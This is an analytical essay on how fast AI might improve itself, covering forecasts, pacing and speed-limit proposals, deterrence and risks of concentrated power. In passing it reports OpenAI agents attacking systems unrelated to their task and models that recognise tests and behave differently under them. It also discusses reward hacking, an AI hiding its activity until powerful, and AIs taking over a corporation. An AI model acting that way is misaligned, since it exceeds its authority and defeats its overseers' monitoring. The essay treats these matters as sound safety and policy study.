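Christiano said METR's recent report and AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science had changed his mind. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that mathematics advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning did the same. He accepted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more compute, but it also attracts far more investment.

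The comparison shows how suddenly a field can speed up once AI becomes good enough at it. It is weaker evidence about the speed of AI research, because AI research requires experiments and checking a proof by computer does not.

Christiano still describes an acceleration rather than a jump. As AI takes over more of AI research, he expects the quantity and quality of research labour to rise, so that ten years of progress might fit into one. The biggest change in his view is that he now expects the intermediate stages to leave the rest of the world little time to adapt. In 2018 he argued that weaker AI would transform the economy before the most powerful AI arrived. If superintelligence came within a year, the economy would still be growing at a fairly ordinary rate when it arrived.

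### Who remains sceptical?

Naam bases his doubts mainly on the data about real work, but he also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, but they do not establish how much came from AI. If most of the acceleration came from spending, the self-improvement loop would be weaker than the November forecasts assume.

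Other forecasters accept that AI research is accelerating but expect full automation later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, if nobody slows down. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Project's model, which put the automation of 99% of AI research at about 2032. He published it nine months before METR's findings about Anthropic, so the estimate may no longer reflect his view.

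Alexander's forecast is cautious for a co-author of *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written before METR's report, he gave AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He thinks nobody knows how fast self-improvement will go, because nobody has seen research done with far more talent than compute. It could stall for lack of chips or become extremely fast. He also gave only a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them.

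Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among the people most worried about AI, the majority think the extreme risks are more likely to arrive in a few years than within months.

### What AI researchers think

Named forecasters are a small group, and many of them know one another. To get a wider range of opinion, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

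Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven people mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

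Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that would require new concepts. Company researchers attributed the difference to having seen earlier objections fail. They also said their employers encouraged discussion of the subject, whereas one academic said raising it could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

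Selection and financial incentives may also explain the company researchers' views. People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which have a financial interest in promising a great deal. But company researchers also see unreleased models and internal results, so their views draw on information that academics lack. We can't tell from the interviews how much of their views comes from that information and how much from selection and incentives.

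The interviews cannot show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some through papers on self-improvement, and recruited ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the recent acceleration.

A year later, the subject had become more respectable. The academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which asks what would happen if automation set off an intelligence explosion. This shows that they take the possibility seriously, but not that they agree on how fast it would be.

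### Does a good forecasting record help?

People who expected rapid AI progress have mostly made more accurate predictions than those who didn't. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd estimated that it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had also been too cautious. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

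This is a good reason to discount superforecasters' caution about next year's test scores, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone's estimate of take-off speed. One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that the length of tasks AI could handle would double every four months and reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, in spring 2027. METR reported that the best models could do a working week's worth of work in November 2026, several months earlier than that guess, yet AI still helped Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

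The AI Futures Project has had the same difficulty. Its benchmark predictions were fairly good, but its take-off forecasts depend on how much AI speeds up research. The team first overestimated that speed-up, then lowered its expectations and underestimated it.

Forecasters could agree about everything up to the day AI takes over all AI research and still expect very different take-offs. Suppose two forecasters expect software efficiency to double in the first 4.5 months after that day. One thinks each later doubling will take 24% less time than the one before, and the other thinks it will take 7% more. Eighteen months after AI takes over, the first expects software to be about 3,400 times as efficient, and the second expects about 12 times.

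## Does a slower take-off make AI easier to keep safe?

A slower take-off would probably make AI safer, mainly because developers could find faults in weaker systems and correct them before building stronger ones. Suppose it takes six months to notice a fault, understand it and test a fix. If AI becomes a thousand times as capable on some measure over ten years, developers can repeat this process 20 times, and each fix has to work on systems only about 1.4 times as capable as the ones they studied. If the same growth takes six months, they can do it only once, and the fix has to work on systems a thousand times as capable.

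### Learning from weaker systems

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, relies heavily on tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that researchers can't try a model in every possible situation, so they test it in a limited number and have to judge how well the results carry over. The results don't carry over perfectly even for a single model. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

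Tests also go out of date, because a new generation of models may easily detect that a simulated workplace is artificial when the previous generation could not. A slow take-off gives researchers time to build more realistic tests for each generation, but in a fast one they may have to rely on tests designed for much weaker systems.

Ord adds that if AI improves a lot between releases, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. A single badly aligned system could also corrupt all its successors if it did the research that produced them. People might not notice. Chan and colleagues point out that when people stop doing the research themselves, they lose expertise and opportunities to find problems.

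These arguments assume that weaker systems have much the same faults as stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the models of 2023, when some people were already calling for a pause, did not meet this condition. They could hardly act independently or deceive anyone, so Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are similar enough to dangerous ones that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, slowing down when AI is near human level is worth more than slowing down for the same length of time several years earlier.

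Some faults might appear only in systems stronger than any developers have tested. An AI that waited until it could hide everything it was doing, as in Yudkowsky's example, might give little warning however slowly it improved. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score falls as its models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But current models have also become better at recognising tests, so it isn't clear how much their behaviour has improved. Small steps don't solve this problem, though they limit how far each new system goes beyond the last one researchers examined.

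### Gradual progress and slow institutions

AI can improve smoothly and still improve too fast for the institutions that are supposed to govern it. If a legislature takes two years to write a law, and starts when AI can do work that takes a professional a week, then at the latest rate METR reports, AI will be able to do work that takes a professional about two years by the time the law is finished.

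This worry assumes that institutions wait for events before they act. Chan and colleagues respond that governments should prepare laws and emergency plans now and activate them as evidence emerges. They also want governments to use AI to work faster.

Preparation helps less where a defence depends on physical work. In computer security, AI could find and repair flaws about as quickly as attackers exploit them. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. So a pace of progress that is safe for computer security may be much too fast for biology.

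### Automated safety research

If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, a fast take-off might be almost as safe as a slow one, because ten years of work on both capabilities and safety could fit into one year. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working alone have already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for situations in which its models misbehave. Automated systems can also supervise more work than people could. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Its monitoring systems checked over a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000.

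The argument assumes that AI can speed up every part of safety work. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as public deliberation. As an invented example, suppose people alone would need ten years to build a dangerous system and eight to learn how to control it, so the safeguards would be ready two years early. If AI made all the capabilities research ten times as fast, the dangerous system would arrive after one year. The safeguards would take 2.6 years, because AI would cut six of the eight years of safety work to 0.6 but couldn't speed up the other two, which consist of trials and public decisions.

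People must also be able to trust the results. A computer can measure whether a new training method is faster, but no simple score shows whether an unfamiliar system will behave well. METR found that models couldn't design useful AI evaluations, which is discouraging because designing evaluations is a large part of safety research.

The best reply is that companies can choose what their AI systems work on. Infobae reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used 6% of its research and development compute for safety. Raising that share to 30% would give safety work five times as much compute and cut the compute for other research and development by about a quarter. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage such shifts with prizes, tax incentives or grants of compute. The extra compute would be most useful once AI could do much of the safety research, provided people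 could still check its work.

### Profits and visible danger

A slow take-off gives investors years to see how profitable AI is. Their money buys more chips and researchers, so early success could make the later stages faster and bring in less careful competitors.

This objection assumes that profits influence developers more than visible dangers do, but there is some evidence against that. Amodei gives two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI's growing role in its own development, and an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But the company says the pause hurt it competitively, and asks for common standards so that careful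 developers don't fall behind.

Investors' reactions are harder to judge. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day it announced a delay to its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay.

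### How a pause can build an overhang

A pause in AI development can turn a gradual rise into a jump, because some resources for building AI can keep growing while developers wait. Suppose governments ban large training runs for a year, but chip production and small experiments continue. The world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, and software becomes three times as efficient. When the ban ends, developers have about ten times as much effective compute to use at once. They may skip the models they would have built during that year, and then no one can learn from those models.

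Anthropic has raised a similar objection to proposals that would limit only the main training run. Companies could spend the time finding better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

The overhang argument assumes that resources accumulate during the pause and that developers can use them all as soon as it ends. A pause that also restricted research into better training methods would build a smaller overhang, though chips would still accumulate unless governments limited their production too. Regulators could end the pause in stages. If they let the effective compute of the largest training run double every four months, a tenfold increase would take about 13 months, and developers would have a reason to build the intermediate models.

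Even if developers caught up completely, they would be no further ahead than without the pause, and safety researchers would have had an extra year with existing models. That year is worth a larger jump afterwards only if researchers can learn enough from those models, which is why Amodei's comparison with bacteria is relevant here.

### Making the acceleration visible

Governments need to know how fast take-off is happening before they can control its speed. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so much of AI research could become automated before outsiders noticed. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose that companies send standard reports, including figures, to governments and independent auditors.

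| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Could an intelligence explosion happen? | how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers; how far compute, data and slow tasks hold them back |
| Has one begun? | the share of research contributions that AI makes; how quickly algorithms become more efficient |
| Are people still in control? | how they decide to use a new model more widely inside the company; incidents involving internal models |

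The spending figures would improve estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort. Generation times (the length of each round), which Ord wants companies to report, would also help. A change in pace takes months to show up in test scores, but a fall in generation time from three months to two weeks would be obvious at once.

Some companies already publish a few such figures voluntarily. Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development work and takes part in more than 90%. These are very different measures of automation, and a company that chooses its own measure could report whichever one makes it look better.

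Chan and colleagues also suggest independent tests before a company starts using a new model internally, or inspectors who work inside the company. American regulators already do something similar at nuclear power stations and large banks. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to what its employees have. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei said the company could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' findings, but promised it could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

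Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the access has so far fallen short of that promise because even a company with nothing else to hide wants to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report on its research show how serious this problem can be. A government inspector with a legal duty of secrecy might see more than a nonprofit that publishes its conclusions, but the public would then learn less.

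### Company thresholds

A company can also commit to stronger precautions once AI speeds up its research by a set amount. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded after reading METR's findings that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

Thresholds of this kind are hard to apply. METR's rough range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so a company with a threshold near 2 could choose an estimate on either side of it, and has an obvious reason to prefer the lower one. Measurement also takes time. If the pace doubled every few months, a company that needed six months of test scores to detect the change might go far past its threshold before it knew. It would be safer to act when the top of the plausible range reaches the threshold, and to let outside evaluators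 decide when that has happened.

### Waiting periods

Reports and thresholds don't slow AI development by themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period, or allowing further development only when adequate safeguards are in place. Data centres could have procedures for pausing particular research projects, and companies could be required to run some automated research on isolated networks.

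In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to slow how fast they improve AI, though not to stop training models. His plan would first place external evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Infobae notes that competitors would need an exemption from American antitrust law to discuss such limits, and that only the first step committed Anthropic to act without others' cooperation.

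On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days for now. It also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says the delay helped its staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

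If a company had to wait before starting work on its next model, each generation would last at least as long as the waiting period. The table shows how long each generation would last under such a rule.

| Time to develop each model | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days (1.2 times as long) | 165 days (1.8 times) |
| 30 days | 44 days (1.5 times) | 105 days (3.5 times) |
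| 7 days | 21 days (3 times) | 82 days (12 times) |

Anthropic's rule would therefore do little to slow development at today's speeds, but would slow it much more if rounds became very short. If weekly rounds each improved software by 10%, for example, the rule would cut the yearly gain from about 140-fold to about fivefold. The real difference would be smaller, because the company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

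Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay or the 14-day rule. The company chose the original training date, decides when its safeguards are good enough, and decides what counts as capabilities research rather than safety work, which it exempts from the rule. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also described one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

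Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to separate capabilities research from other work, for rules that would limit how much compute companies use to improve AI. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some safety and product work, and count doubtful cases as capabilities research so that companies gain little by relabelling capabilities research as exempt work. They treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but it might miss discoveries that take little compute, such as Muon, a training method that came out of a contest for small models.

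### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits would rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

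Such limits would slow AI only when safeguards fell behind. A developer could continue as soon as it showed its safeguards were adequate, whereas Amodei's waiting period would apply however good they were. The two plans also differ in who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI relies on agreement between companies and doesn't specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed evaluators to have the power to block a model's training or use.

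OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better. Developers usually track its logarithm, called the loss. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on perplexity. He expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could come faster than improvements in monitoring. According to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026), one condition for passing a limit might be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes down.

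Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model only after its main training run, before the developer improves it by rewarding success at tasks. IT之家 lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

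| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the pace of Anthropic's earlier models. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reward-based training, which can teach a model to pursue a high score in ways its developers never wanted.

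OpenAI's record supports this criticism. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that period. But loss has fallen rapidly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would have much more effect now.

Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing progress. Kaplan suggests combining several measures, including tests of finished models, tracking of how much AI speeds up research,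 outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. This seems sensible because a company that manipulated one of these would still have to satisfy the others.

### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Some American politicians want to ban recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that Casar considered a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

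Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *ChinaTalk*, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counters in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Mowshowitz wants him to explain whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country took part, since Amodei's argument about authoritarian states would not apply then.

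A ban would also have to define what it forbids. Banning recursive self-improvement in the broad sense would stop programmers at AI companies from using coding tools they already rely on. A ban on research without human involvement would be much narrower, but a company could comply by having an employee approve every AI proposal without reading it. Legislators could instead limit the share of research that AI leads, if inspectors could measure that share reliably.

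Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. Slowing AI development would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments. A temporary ban could create an overhang too, unless it restricted research and computing power as well as the largest training runs.

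## Would a fast take-off give one company or state decisive power?

A fast take-off would make it more likely that one company or state dominates the rest, because a lead of a few months would represent much more progress. In the extreme case, the leader would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. It could then stop its competitors and become a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single body able to settle the world's most important decisions.

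Bostrom compares the length of take-off with the usual time gap between rival projects. In six military and space technologies, the second superpower trailed the first by between one month (putting a person in space) and five years (missiles with several independently aimed warheads). If take-off lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate. A take-off of months or a few years could produce either outcome.

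One project can reach superintelligence well before another even if their take-offs overlap. In Bostrom's example, AI takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, the point after which it improves mainly through its own work, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches crossover. KatjaGrace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, another part of the reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, that most of a project's improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world should therefore improve about as fast during that period, so a project is more likely to pull away after crossover.

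### How much is a six-month lead worth?

Suppose two companies improve AI at today's pace, and one is six months ahead. The leader then automates its research and starts to improve AI ten times as fast. After six months it has made five years' progress, while the follower has only reached the point where the leader began to accelerate. The table shows how the gap, measured in progress at today's pace, depends on what the follower does.

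| When the follower also accelerates | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 years | 9.5 years | 9.5 years |
| Six months after the leader | 5 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 6 months | 6 months | 18 days |

The middle row applies if the follower is on the same path as the leader. The follower is still only six months behind by the calendar, but the leader's AI is now five years of progress ahead. If AI then approaches a ceiling, as in the last phase of Ord's four-phase explosion, the follower reaches it six months after the leader. The advantage would be temporary unless the leader used those months to stop the follower.

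A mild version of this effect, in which faster progress widens the gap between a leader and its rivals, may already be happening. A six-month lead was worth about 7.5 points on Anthropic's capability index at the company's pace before October 2025, and is worth about 14.5 points at its recent pace.

### Kokotajlo's case for a soft take-off

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project might also pull far ahead in a gradual take-off. Kokotajlo grants Christiano's expectation that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and thinks that a great power of the industrial era could have conquered the world with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the whole world of 1910. If change is 10 to 100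 times as fast, a lead of four months to three years should be enough.

Leads of that length are fairly common. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Kokotajlo expects the leading AI companies to stop sharing their discoveries but keep using everyone else's. The company with the most secret discoveries would then have the most discoveries in total, even though the rest of the world combined innovates faster. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a soft take-off would let one project dominate.

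The essay equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, which is too high. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years, so it would reach the 30-year mark only if change were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake and, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdrew the central argument of his original essay. The essay had treated a lead in discoveries as if it were a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, so it is a year behind. If AI makes everyone's research ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 a year and is only five weeks behind. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret discoveries.

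The review compares the companies to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. If each company makes all its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the companies' progress comes from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

Whether the leader gains decisive power depends on how much of its progress happens in-house. If take-off is spread across the world economy, most progress happens outside the leader, and its lead shrinks automatically. In a software intelligence explosion inside one company, more of the progress would be in-house, because the company's own AI would do most of the research. Kokotajlo thinks that even in a take-off lasting several years, a corporation that did 30% of the strategically important research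 at the start could probably gain a decisive advantage.

A commenter asks whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in discoveries rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo accepts that it might. If so, the growing distance between the cars (the lead in discoveries) matters more than the constant three-second gap (the lead in time).

### Why there might be many competitors

Hanson has doubted since the 2008 debate that one project would pull far ahead. He asks how a project with a tiny share of the world's resources could become better at innovation than everyone else put together, when its competitors would also be using AI to improve AI. Keeping discoveries secret would stop others from building on them, but the project would also lose revenue. Hanson imagines someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and pictures a single object that a blacksmith could forge.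 Industry took thousands of inventions and developed in thousands of places, and Hanson expects the same of superintelligence.

New technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling or leasing them widely than by keeping them to themselves. In a guest section of Katja Grace's guide, Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and considers this possible but unlikely. Even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces.

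The leading AI companies are now far larger than that. By Todd's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. A company with a budget of $50 billion would need a 200-fold gain to match what Christiano's billion-dollar team would have after a 10,000-fold gain. That is still a huge increase, but fewer than ten doublings. But a company of this size can't grow unnoticed, and Christiano thinks a dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets taken by force than to get away with seizing other people's.

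One reader of the guide objects that a project could overpower the world's armies or steal what others produce, instead of outproducing them. Christiano replies that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that war also needs large investments in people and equipment. But he agrees that a very fast jump in ability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. He also told Kokotajlo that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. They still disagree, largely about whether a company could do the same.

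### Can followers keep up?

Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. AI may be easier to copy. A competitor can hire people who know the leader's methods or download open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. It can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

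Competitors can also steal a model, since a trained model is a set of files. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, judge that China very likely could steal a leading American model if it wanted to. They put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed ones. Followers have stayed within months of the leaders, but if the leaders' pace has doubled, the same number of months represents twice as much progress.

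The gap between companies' public models can also understate the gap between their best ones. When METR assessed Anthropic, for example, the company had several models newer than any the public could use. If a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, a competitor six months behind its public models is nine months behind its best one. Outsiders can't distil a model whose outputs they never see. The company can still earn money from its weaker models while it keeps the best one private, which partly answers Hanson's point about the cost of secrecy.

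Even a successful thief may lack the chips to make full use of a stolen model. Suppose a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute steals an AI that can do all AI research. The follower can run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so with the λ of 0.6 used earlier in Jones's equation, the leader would make progress about four times as fast. This estimate leaves out the leader's further advantage in running experiments. Copying therefore does more to close a gap in algorithms than a gap in compute.

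The effect of a theft also depends on when it happens. A stolen chatbot saves a competitor some months of work, but a stolen model that can do AI research lets the competitor accelerate too, which moves it from the top row of the table towards the bottom one.

### Why a rival might strike first

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyber operations. Rivals who expected this might attack, or threaten to, before the lead became too large. In the example with the two companies, the follower's position gets worse every week for six months, so if it waited for proof of the leader's intentions, it could be too late to resist.

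Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope to use this threat to create stability. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name and much of its logic from mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, which might use a cyberattack or a limited strike on a data centre.

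Wildeford and Delaney break the reasoning into steps: superintelligence would let one country dominate, the other country would rather risk war than accept this, and the leading country would rather limit its AI than fight. Both countries would therefore hold back.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons works. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually detect it before impact and tell who is responsible. AI improves gradually, so no single step obviously calls for an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that AI leads has risen steeply, but it is hard to say at what percentage a rival should act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the deterrence proposal assumes.

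Sabotage might also fail or provoke a more damaging response. A company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a country that sabotaged an American project would risk nuclear war. That risk might make a threat of sabotage hard to believe.

In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal argues that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research would be a usable red line. Such research would probably take months to produce a decisive lead, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. But this makes deterrence depend on the speed of take-off. If a rival needs three months to detect the change and another month to decide and act, a leader working at ten times today's pace will already have made more than three years' worth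 of progress. If take-off lasts only weeks, the sabotage will come too late. Deterrence is most practical in slower take-offs, where a decisive lead is also less likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival built an insurmountable lead. They say states would threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats predictable. This is a good reason to agree on red lines in advance, but it doesn't show that states could detect a violation. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the same weakness, noting that such schemes assume rivals can monitor progress up to some level and interrupt it early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans.

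*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, partly because it would prevent a race by slowing both sides, but expects it to delay advanced AI rather than stop it for good. The paper adds that deterrence could become more dangerous if AI projects became so resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage that only missile strikes remained as a threat. Better security would make theft harder but could make a crisis more violent. The defender of MAIM counts stealing a model as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between rivals without destroying anything.

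### Taking power from inside

A group needs a much smaller lead to take over its own country than to dominate the world. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. For example, people with secret or privileged access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

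Automation could later remove a more basic check on power. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Suppose an illegal order takes 10,000 people to carry out and fails if 1,000 of them refuse. If AI does all but 50 of the jobs, the person giving the order needs only 50 willing people.

A company could gain political power without confronting an army. Kokotajlo imagines a corporation taking over the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, perhaps with some dirty tricks, and notes that small groups often gain control of large organisations. Kokotajlo usually imagines that AIs have already taken over the corporation.

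The size of a project is a poor guide to how many people control it. Bostrom's example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak but answered to the American government and, through it, to the electorate. An AI company with thousands of staff might be controlled by a few executives. If the company holds back its best model because it is unsafe to release, those executives are also among the few people who can use it.

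Forethought treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Some safeguards, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. Forethought also suggests spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties in each one. Wide access makes a secret advantage harder to build, though it also gives more people the means to misuse AI.

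### From a lead in AI to real power

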